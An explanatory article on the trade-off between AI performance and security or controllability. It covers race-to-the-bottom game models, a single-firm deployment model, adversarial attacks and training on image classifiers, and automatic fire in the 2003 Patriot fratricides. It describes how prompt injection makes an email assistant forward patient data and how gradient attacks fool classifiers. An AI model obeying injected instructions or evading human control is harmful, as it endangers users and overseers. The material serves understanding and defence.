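# The trade-off between performance and security or controllability in AI systems

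## What is traded against what, and why anyone gives up control

People who build or run an AI system often face a trade-off between performance, meaning how much the system does, and security or controllability, meaning how well they can protect, predict or stop it. A company can let a software assistant act without asking permission, which makes the work faster, but then nobody catches mistakes before they happen. An air force can let a computer fire without waiting for a human operator, which saves seconds but gives the operator no chance to object. The trade-off comes up in machine-learning research, aviation, corporate computing and military procurement, and specialists disagree about how often the conflict is real rather than a result of poor design.

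### Six properties that come apart

The word "safe" is too broad to be useful in these arguments. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders American national-security agencies to adopt AI faster, defines five narrower terms. It does not define performance, although its definition of robustness depends on the word.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Performance | How much of its intended work a system does, and how fast, when nobody is attacking it |
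| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions |
| Robustness | Keeping up performance when conditions change, including conditions the designers did not plan for |
| Security | Protection of a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability against people who try to subvert it |
| Controllability | The ability of those in charge to monitor what a system does and to correct or stop it |
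| Steerability | The ability to shape a system's behaviour towards chosen objectives |

Confidentiality means secrets stay secret, integrity means nobody tampers with the data or the system, and availability means the system works when its owners need it.

An AI assistant that answers a dental practice's e-mail and books appointments performs very well if it handles nine in ten requests within a minute. It is reliable if it keeps this up week after week on ordinary mail without double-booking. A reliable assistant may still not be robust, and may fail when the practice changes its opening hours or patients start writing in Portuguese. One that copes with every kind of honest mail may still be insecure, if a stranger can make it forward the patient list by hiding an instruction in a message (an attack called prompt injection). A secure assistant may still be hard to control, if it keeps no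 log and the receptionist can't stop it when she notices it sending three hundred wrong reminders. Even with a complete log and a stop button, she may be unable to steer it, if it keeps filling the earliest gap in the diary however often she tells it to leave mornings free for emergencies.

In practice, the distinction between accidents and attacks matters most. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, separates cases where an AI system misbehaves though nobody means harm from cases where an attacker constructs an input to force a specific result. An email assistant's low error rate on ordinary mail is no evidence of how it will behave when someone studies it in order to fool it.

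Nobody can see these properties by looking at the finished product. Engineers have to gather evidence of them through testing, evaluation, verification and validation. This evidence, called assurance, takes time to gather, so a hurried buyer can give it up too.

### The frontier

Suppose the dental practice can pick from three designs. The numbers are invented.

| Design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeed |
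|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 2% |
| C | 75% | 8% |

The practice has no reason to buy C, because B completes five more tasks in every hundred and blocks most of the attacks that C would let through. Choosing B over A also gives more protection, but B completes ten fewer tasks in every hundred, so the practice has to decide whether the protection is worth the lost work. A and B, but not C, lie on what economists call a frontier, the set of designs that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in the other.

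The best point on the frontier depends on how much damage a successful attack does. If the practice receives 1,000 requests and 10 attacks a month, design A completes 100 more requests than B and lets through, on average, 0.8 more attacks. If each completed request saves $5, the extra requests are worth $500, so A is better as long as a successful attack does less than $625 of damage. The damage might stay below that for an assistant that can only move appointments, but it would almost certainly be higher for one that can open patient records, and B would then be better.

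Most disputes about the trade-off are about whether a system sits at C or on the frontier. An engineer who has improved a system at C will report that the added security did not reduce performance, an engineer who has moved one from A to B will report that it reduced performance a lot, and both can be right. New designs can also move the frontier. If someone invents one that completes 90% of tasks and stops all but 2% of attacks, A and B both become bad choices. A loss of performance can therefore be called unavoidable only as far as anyone knows. The 2% is also uncertain, because it counts only the attacks that somebody thought to try.

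### Reasons to expect a conflict, and a reason to doubt it

The most obvious reason to expect a real conflict is that controls take away things the system needs for its work. Human approval takes time, monitoring uses computing power, and withholding a permission rules out every task that depends on it. Restrictions can also hinder honest users. One argument in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* is that the skill that helps an attacker exploit a software flaw also helps a defender find and repair it.

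Greater capability also makes each failure more damaging, because owners give a better assistant more to do and therefore wider access. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, uses the term "authority exposure" for this combination of data access, reach into other systems and delegated decisions. A weak assistant that falls for a trick might misplace an appointment, but a strong one with access to billing and records can do damage that takes months to undo. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents (systems that act on their own through software tools) more privileges than necessary, and only 22% applied their access rules consistently. These figures support the worry about damage, but they also suggest that many of these organisations are at C, because a privilege that an agent doesn't need adds nothing to performance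 and removing it should have little downside.

Training is a third source of conflict. It adjusts one large set of numbers that produces all of a model's behaviour, including both its skill and its obedience. Rewarding a model for solving harder problems can therefore change how it responds to instructions, even if nobody intended or measured the change. This side effect is not necessarily harmful or large, and it may depend on the training method. Only experiments can determine how a given model is affected.

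An opposing view is that an unreliable system does not perform in the first place. *The New Iron Triangle* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), takes this position. Defence buyers traditionally say that a programme can have only two of speed, low cost and capability. ARI argues that with AI the contested quality is reliability, and that the Pentagon is sacrificing it. ARI considers this a mistake by the Pentagon's own standards, because a targeting system that is fast and sophisticated but raises many false alarms "isn't capable". The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* similarly warns that a department without standard tests for safety risks buying models that underperform.

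ARI's positive example is Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that put developers, security staff and IT operations into one team and delivered war-planning software to its users within months. ARI credits the speed to the early attention to security. That may be correct, but one successful team with no comparison is weak evidence for a general rule. The essay's negative example, the US Navy's Littoral Combat Ship, is better evidence. The Navy bought the ship for speed and low cost and postponed the early experiments, and it got overruns, delays and ships that could not do their main job.

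The argument works best for reliability, where it is almost true by definition, since a system that keeps failing completes less work. It is weaker for security, because the dental assistant that would obey a stranger's hidden instruction does its job well until a stranger sends one. For controllability, *Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 report from ARI, makes the bolder claim that meaningful human control over autonomous weapons need not reduce tactical speed. A human decision takes time, so this can be true only when the rest of the engagement leaves enough time for one.

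### Why a rival makes actors cut safety

Without a rival, a buyer who knows how much damage an attack would do will pick a sensible point on the trade-off frontier and stay there. If the same buyer has to compete with a rival, it may pick a riskier point than either of them wants.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the simplest version of the argument. It models the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows the growth of capability, a country that pauses alone loses ground, so both keep going. But this result follows almost automatically, because the measure of security leaves out the disaster that the pause was supposed to prevent.

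Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put the disaster in. Two states compete to build a powerful military technology. Each has a research capability *x*, which reflects things like its wealth and military spending, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety comes straight out of performance:

$$k = x - s$$

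In this model, "safety" is the probability that the winner's technology works as intended instead of causing a disaster that hits both states equally. Disasters from accidents, attacks and loss of control all count the same.

The state with the higher performance is more likely to win, but not certain to. State *i* beats state *j* with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}}$$

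where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small lead counts. With a performance lead of 0.1, the formula gives the leader a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 73% when *m* is 10 and over 99% when *m* is 50. Low values suit early research, when luck decides a great deal, and high values suit the last stretch of a well-understood project. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940 estimates of the uranium-235 needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the American government poured in money and pressed ahead.

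It remains to say what the states want. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. Watching the rival win safely is worth 1 − *η*, where *η* (the Greek letter eta) stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1 a state would as soon see a disaster as see its rival win; near 0 it hardly minds who wins. Each state therefore tries to maximise

$$u_i = s_i P_i + (1-\eta)\, s_j P_j$$

Cutting safety raises the chance of winning and lowers the value of the win.

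#### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest in the extreme case where the slightest lead guarantees a win and each state knows both states' capabilities. The leader's safety then equals the capability gap divided by enmity, capped at 1, and the laggard's safety equals that figure multiplied by 1 − *η*.

Suppose the leader's capability is 1.0, the laggard's is 0.6 and enmity is 0.8. The capability gap is 0.4, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, and the laggard chooses (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1. Both end up with a performance of 0.5, the leader wins narrowly, and there is an even chance of disaster.

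Both would do better if each chose full safety. The leader would still win, with a performance of 0 against −0.4, and there would be no disaster. The payoffs would be 1 for the leader and 0.2 for the laggard, twice the 0.5 and 0.1 they get in the race. But full safety does not hold, because once the leader has settled on it, the laggard can cut its own safety to 0.59, move ahead with a performance of 0.01, and expect a payoff of 0.59 instead of 0.2. The leader anticipates this and cuts its safety to 0.5, the point where overtaking stops being worthwhile. To get ahead, the laggard would then have to go below a safety of 0.1, and a win that unsafe is worth no more to it than letting the leader win.

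| Capability gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

The leader takes no safety risks when it has a comfortable lead or a tolerable rival, but becomes reckless when the race is close and bitter. These percentages are not forecasts, but the mechanism matches a worry in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable.

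#### What states know about each other

Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the game under three conditions: capabilities are public, private (each state knows only its own), or unknown (no state knows even its own).

Ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge. A state that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind does not know whether cutting corners would help, so it mostly refrains. Under private knowledge, states with low capability suspect that they are behind and gamble. Public knowledge makes rivals more cautious if they learn that they are far apart, but leads them to cut safety sharply if they learn that they are close. The net effect depends on decisiveness (*m*). In the main numerical illustration, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. Risk also tends to grow with decisiveness, and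 it grows further if the losing state can cause a disaster too, because each state then keeps less of the benefit of its own caution.

The historical cases are suggestive at best. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the late 1950s as their example of a race where knowledge is private and the supposed gap is wide. Soviet leaders boasted of their missile production, the US Air Force believed that it was far behind, and the United States built quickly; by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Their example of public knowledge and a narrow gap is the satellite Sputnik, after which the United States revived its own delayed programme and reached orbit within four months. Each combination of conditions gets only one example, which is too few to test the model. The missile case also fits loosely, since it mainly shows a state building more weapons, while the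 model is about states building less safe ones.

#### Where the race models disagree

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, presents a related model that casts doubt on whether safety research is the remedy and whether close races are the danger. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait until it understands the technology better. A more powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster.

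Making the technology safer can then raise the total risk, because a state that had been holding back decides that deployment is now worth the risk. Economists call this risk compensation. In Stafford and colleagues' example of mild enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have if the chance of disaster per attempt is under about 17%. Slightly above that figure, the laggard can hold back. A safety improvement that lowers the chance from just over 17% to just under it therefore makes the race more dangerous, even though each attempt is safer. Large improvements avoid this problem, because past a certain point every further gain in safety lowers the total risk.

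In this model, a capable laggard facing a bitter enemy is the reckless party, and the shared risk falls when it catches up. This is nearly the reverse of the worked example, apparently because states here have the option to wait. A state that has caught up can take time to learn more before it deploys, whereas in the one-shot game a narrow gap only makes a small cut in safety more tempting. Judging whether a close race between real countries or companies is dangerous therefore requires first deciding which game describes it, and that can't be determined from the models.

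Researchers also disagree about whether fear of the disaster restrains anyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that safety rises, or at least does not fall, as a disaster becomes more damaging. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to wait or deploy, because it enters every player's payoff in the same way and cancels out. The game in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) allows for some restraint. It is based on a proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, to slow the most advanced AI development so that safety research can catch up. Two firms choose their speed while a safety threshold rises steadily. In the pattern of play that the paper analyses, the firm behind always races, and the firm ahead goes a chosen distance past the threshold and then pauses.

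### A single firm with no rival

Competition is not the only thing that makes capability and security pull against each other. Choi studies one firm, with no competitor, that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on protecting it. Its profit is

$$\pi = (\theta+\mu)\alpha - \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+d}\,\lambda\alpha\theta - d$$

The firm chooses *α*, the breadth of deployment, and *d*, its spending on defence. The AI's capability is *θ*, and *μ* measures how ready the organisation is to use it. The first term is the benefit of deployment, and *α*²/2 is the cost of reorganising work around the system, which grows with *α*. The expected loss is the probability of a breach, *α*/(*α* + *d*), multiplied by the damage it would do, *λαθ*. The probability rises with deployment and falls with defence. *λ* measures how badly a breach would hurt the firm, given how well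 it has isolated its data and limited its systems' privileges.

If security were no concern, the firm would deploy *θ* + *μ*. With the risk included, it deploys *θ* + *μ* + 1 − 2√(*λθ*) once *λθ* exceeds 1, the point above which defence is worth paying for. The firm therefore withholds 2√(*λθ*) − 1 of deployment for security reasons. Choi calls this amount the security discount, and it grows with capability.

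To illustrate, Choi sets *μ* at 2 and scales *λ* to IBM's figures for the average cost of a data breach in 2024. This gives a *λ* of 0.71 for retail, where a breach costs $3.48 million on average, and 2.00 for healthcare, where it costs $9.77 million.

| Capability (*θ*) | Deployment if there were no risk | Retail: deployed | Retail: withheld | Healthcare: deployed | Healthcare: withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
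| 1 | 3 | 2.29 | 0.71 | 1.17 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.62 | 1.38 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.08 | 1.92 | 1.10 | 3.90 |
| 5 | 7 | 4.23 | 2.77 | 1.68 | 5.32 |

Both industries hold back more as the AI improves. In healthcare, the hospital even uses less of the system as its capability rises from 1 to 2. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. It appears whenever *λ* is above 1 and capability is below *λ*, because a more capable system then raises security costs faster than output. A firm in this position can also be right to turn down an upgrade altogether. The units are arbitrary, and Choi says the figures are not estimates of what any industry deploys.

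The firm in this model counts only its own losses, so when a breach also hurts customers and business partners, it deploys more than would be best for everyone. In Choi's illustration for financial services, where outsiders lose as much as the firm does, the firm deploys 1.84, while a regulator who could limit deployment but not dictate defence spending would allow 0.26. Choi also concedes that competition might push firms to adopt advanced systems they would otherwise reject.

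### What both models take for granted

Each model assumes a conflict and derives its consequences. In the race, gaining a unit of safety always means losing exactly one unit of performance, so every state is on the frontier by assumption and nobody can become safer without giving up performance. Choi's conflict depends on the premise that more capable AI comes with wider authority. Choi presents this as a description of badly governed firms, not as a law of technology. If a firm gave each system only the access its task required, more capable systems would not automatically get wider authority, so the paradox would disappear and the security discount would stop growing with capability. In terms of the invented designs, Choi's hospital is partly stuck at C because rebuilding access controls takes years, while AI models improve in months.

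Both models also compress security and control into one or two numbers, and both assume that decision-makers know how effective a given amount of protection will be, which real buyers seldom do. Choi's attacker does not respond when a firm becomes a richer target, and the firm decides once, without learning from experience. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat decisiveness as fixed, although in their own account of the atomic bomb it rose as the work advanced. They also treat each state's budget as fixed, so no state can stay out. They acknowledge that it is restrictive to assume that safety research reduces performance linearly and that its effects are known. Earlier work by Trager and others let the shape of the trade-off vary, and in that work states chose more safety when the first steps towards it reduced performance only a little.

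## Image classifiers: accuracy against resistance to attack

Some of the most precise work on the trade-off concerns image classifiers, which assign each photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. An ordinary classifier that labels nine in ten test photographs correctly can get all of them wrong after an attacker alters the pixels, even if the changes are too slight for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. One training method gives real protection against them but makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary photographs, and researchers disagree about whether this loss is avoidable.

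### How the attack and the defence work

A digital colour image is a list of numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel. Under the usual rules, an attacker can change every number by up to a fixed amount, called the attack budget and written *ε*. With a budget of 8/255, each number can rise or fall by up to 8. Clean accuracy measures performance as the share of unaltered images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the strongest attack within the budget. Despite its name, robust accuracy measures security, because the changes come from a deliberate attacker.

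A classifier's loss is a number that is high when the classifier's answer is wrong. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which way to change each pixel to raise the loss. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, takes a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the allowed size, and repeats.

Adversarial training builds this attack into the training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimax problem, in which one side minimises what the other maximises:

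$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_w(x'),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *w* the network's adjustable numbers, *f_w* the network's output and *L* the loss. The inner part represents an attacker, who looks for the altered image *x′* with the highest loss without changing any pixel value by more than *ε*. The outer part represents a defender, who adjusts *w* to minimize the average of these worst-case losses. In practice, a computer attacks a batch of training images, adjusts the network to label the attacked versions correctly, and then attacks the adjusted network.

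Adversarial training with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation per round as ordinary training, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Mądry and colleagues also found that the network has to be larger, because a boundary that lies some distance from every image is more complicated than one that only separates the classes.

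The method also reduces clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) measured the drop on CIFAR-10, a standard set of thumbnail photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck.

| Attack budget | Ordinary training: clean | Ordinary training: robust | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.20% | 0.99% | 89.64% | 69.92% |
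| 4/255 | 92.20% | 0.08% | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 92.20% | 0.00% | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Training on half clean and half attacked images did not remove the trade-off. At a perturbation size of 8/255, it restored about five points of clean accuracy but lost about four points of robust accuracy.

### A proof that the loss can be unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues proved that for some kinds of data no training method can avoid the trade-off between accuracy and resistance to attack. In their artificial data, each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals *y* with probability *p* and −*y* otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number from a normal distribution with mean *cy* and variance 1, where *c* is small, so it is only weakly correlated with the label.

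Suppose *p* is 0.95, *c* is 0.03 and there are 10,000 weak features. One weak feature predicts the label 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 predicts it 99.9% of the time because the noise cancels out. A classifier built only for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features. An attacker who can shift each feature by up to 0.06 can then make every weak feature favour the wrong label as strongly as it favoured the right one, so the average is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign.

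The theorem covers every possible classifier, not just this one. If a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least 1 − *δ*, and the attacker's budget is at least 2*c*, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With *p* = 0.95 and *δ* = 0.01, the bound is 19 × 0.01 = 0.19, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data is at most 19% accurate under attack.

Counting examples shows why. Out of 1,000 clean examples, the strong feature is right in 950 and wrong in 50. In those 50, the weak features taken together point to the correct label. A classifier with 99% accuracy can make only 10 mistakes, so it can follow the strong feature in at most 10 of the 50, or one in five. When an attacker reverses the weak features, the strong and weak features conflict in the other 950 examples just as they did in the 50, and no classifier can tell the two situations apart. It will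 again follow the strong feature at most one time in five, although that feature is now right, so it will classify at most 190 of the 950 correctly, or 19% of all 1,000 examples. In the remaining 50 attacked examples, both kinds of feature point to the wrong label. A classifier could get these right only by going against all its features, which would use up the 10 mistakes it is allowed on clean examples for almost no gain.

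The argument assumes that the classes overlap after the attack. The strong feature is sometimes wrong, and the attacker's budget is large enough to make the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other. If the strong feature were always right (*p* = 1), a classifier could use it alone and make no errors, with or without an attack. More data would not remove the trade-off, because the proof covers even a classifier designed with full knowledge of the probabilities.

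Even in this artificial setting, a classifier can gain good protection by giving up little accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% both with and without an attack. Its clean accuracy is about five points lower than the averaging classifier's, but its robust accuracy is almost 95 points higher. The bound severely limits robust accuracy only when a classifier must achieve the last few points of clean accuracy.

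### Making the trade-off adjustable

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the conflict into a setting that an engineer can choose. They split the robust error, the share of images that a classifier gets wrong under attack, into two parts:

$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

The natural error counts images that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. The boundary error counts images that it gets right but that lie within the attacker's reach of the line between two classes. Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

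$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(f_w(x),\,y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_w(x),\,f_w(x')\big)\right]$$

The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The second penalises the network when its answer changes under attack, whether or not the original answer was right. Because the second term does not use the correct label, engineers can also apply it to unlabelled photographs. The weight *β* (1/*λ* in the paper's notation) sets how much stability counts relative to correctness. Zhang and colleagues varied *β* on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 0.031, about 8/255.

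| Weight on stability (*β*) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As robust accuracy rises, each further point requires a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by about 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4, but raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 more points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the trade-off almost disappears. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lifts robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% at an attack budget of 0.1 and lowers clean accuracy by a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because digits are easier to classify.

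These figures trace the frontier of one method with one network. They can't show whether another method would do better on both counts.

### The reply: real photographs are far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether the classes in real image collections are close enough for the Tsipras theorem to apply. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and searched each training set for the closest pair of images with different labels.

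| Image collection | Usual attack budget | Closest pair from different classes | Distance ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet (animal photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The SVHN figure excludes three faulty examples out of 73,257, and Restricted ImageNet needed a similar small clean-up. In CIFAR-10, the two most similar photographs from different classes differ by 54 steps out of 255 in at least one colour value, while the attacker can change each value by up to 8 steps.

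If images from different classes are always at least 2*r* apart, some classifier has perfect accuracy both on clean images and under any attack that moves an image by less than *r*. One such classifier chooses the class that contains the nearest image. An image starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2*r* from every other, so after the attack it is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from the others, and the label doesn't change. This argument doesn't apply to the Tsipras data because their classes overlap. The Tsipras theorem also requires an attack budget that is far larger, relative to the distance between classes, than the usual ones.

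The proof is correct, but it is little help in building the classifier. The ideal rule measures the distance to every image that could belong to a class, but an engineer has only a sample. Any finite collection has some gap between its classes, as long as no image appears under two labels, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap might shrink as the collection grows. They also warn that curated collections leave out much of the difficulty of real life.

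Their experiments give more practical evidence that the training is at fault. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images and 44% on new ones. Its clean accuracy was 99.8% on the training images and 83.5% on new ones. The network was therefore both accurate and robust on the images it had trained on, but much less so on new ones, a gap that more data or better training might reduce.

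Yang and colleagues tried dropout as a remedy. This routine technique switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. With TRADES on SVHN, at a weight of 3, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both improved, the network trained without dropout had not reached the best achievable trade-off. The results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. Dropout also helped TRADES there, but with plain adversarial training it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

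### Where the scores stand

Researchers compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each classifier with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It also records any stronger attack that someone finds. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the reference benchmark, although Bunzel reports in *VanillaBench* (2026) that the leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024. Bunzel compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinary classifiers.

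The first two rows below are the leading entries on RobustBench in April 2026, and the third is the top ImageNet entry in Bunzel's comparison. ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The last row is from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), in which Wang, Li and colleagues first trained a very large network on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion web images.

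| Test | Attack budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary classifier, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |
| ImageNet, with web images | 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 91.00% |

The early defences did worse on both measures than later ones. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy, and the best version of TRADES had 84.9% and 56.6%. Those robust scores also came from a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Much of the loss that researchers saw in 2018 was therefore avoidable, but avoiding it took larger networks and far more images and computation.

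All robust accuracy scores are provisional, because a better attack can only lower them. MeanSparse scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would put it in first place, but a more carefully aimed attack reduced this to 73.10%. Zhang and colleagues list five older defences that worked by hiding the direction in which an attacker should change the image. A later attack cut the robust accuracy of these defences to between 0% and 15%.

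The last column of the table overstates the accuracy lost to protection, because the best ordinary classifiers often have better designs or more training data. Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same design and found that clean accuracy fell by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. One robust ImageNet model beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.4 points, but this is weak evidence that the trade-off has disappeared, because Bunzel took the ImageNet baselines from an older training recipe even though an improved one exists.

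Whether the loss of accuracy is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose the choice is between the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which fails on every attacked image, and the best robust one. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust classifier makes fewer of them only when more than about 7% of images come from an attacker. If a mistake caused by an attacker does 100 times as much damage as other mistakes, the threshold drops to about one image in 1,300. Attacks on a photo album would rarely reach either threshold, but attacks on a filter for banned images might, since people have a reason to attack it.

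### Whether more data and larger models will close the gap

Bartoldson and colleagues, who built the leading CIFAR-10 entry, trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of computer-generated images and fitted a formula to the results. They found that earlier record models used computing power inefficiently. By better balancing network size and data, they matched the previous record with 20% less computation in training and 70% less when running the model. They trained their record model on 300 million generated images.

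The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Even with unlimited data, current methods would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to reach human level, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern AI chips. The record model needed a little over 10²¹ operations. Progress on this test therefore depends more on better methods than on more computing power.

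Part of the remaining gap may not be due to flaws in the classifiers. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that people would also score only about 90% on this test, because roughly one attacked image in ten no longer looks like its original class. If an attack turns a horse into something most people would not call a horse, the benchmark still counts "horse" as the only right answer. This also complicates the argument from separation. Real photographs of different classes may be far apart, but an attacker can create images that lie between them. For those images, the ideal classifier of Yang and colleagues would keep giving the old label even after people had stopped agreeing with it.

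A broader test found similarly modest gains from scale. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, against random noise, masks, image corruption and changes of style. Ten times as much data reduced the success rate of these attacks by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images were more robust than others trained on much larger, less selective collections. Most of these tests do not involve an attacker who studies the particular model, so they measure robustness to changed conditions more than security.

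A high robust score also covers only small changes to existing photographs. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures that pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers labelled differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. A classifier matched people's choices about half the time on pictures designed to set it against another, no better than chance, while the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. Another 17 robust models, not used to make the pictures, agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues had hoped that robust training would bring classifiers closer to human vision. It may do so to some extent, but an attacker who can submit any picture,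 not just a slightly altered one, can still find many that people and the classifier label differently.

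## The Patriot missile system in 2003: automatic fire and friendly aircraft

Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, also depends on a classifier, which sorts the objects on its radar into types such as aircraft and ballistic missiles. The classifier uses programmed rules about how each type flies instead of training on labelled photographs. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries twice fired at what the system had labelled an enemy missile and hit a friendly jet, killing three airmen in all. No attacker had tried to fool the system. The Army had given up some controllability for speed, which left crews little chance to catch a mistake.

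### What happens when the operator does nothing

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks threats but fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes semi-automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* as in-the-loop control, because a person makes each decision. Automatic mode is a form of on-the-loop control, in which a person supervises and steps in when something looks wrong.

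The semi-automatic and automatic modes are similar, but they differ in what happens when the operator does not respond. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to object before acting. This difference matters most when the operator is slow or confused. A missed decision can let an enemy missile through in semi-automatic mode or kill a friendly crew in automatic mode.

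The Army moved towards automatic mode because of ballistic missiles. Hawley considers intercepting them too complex and too fast for a person to direct, and a mass attack makes the problem worse. If ten missiles arrived within a minute, an operator who needed 20 seconds for each decision could respond to only three.

### Logic borrowed from nuclear defence

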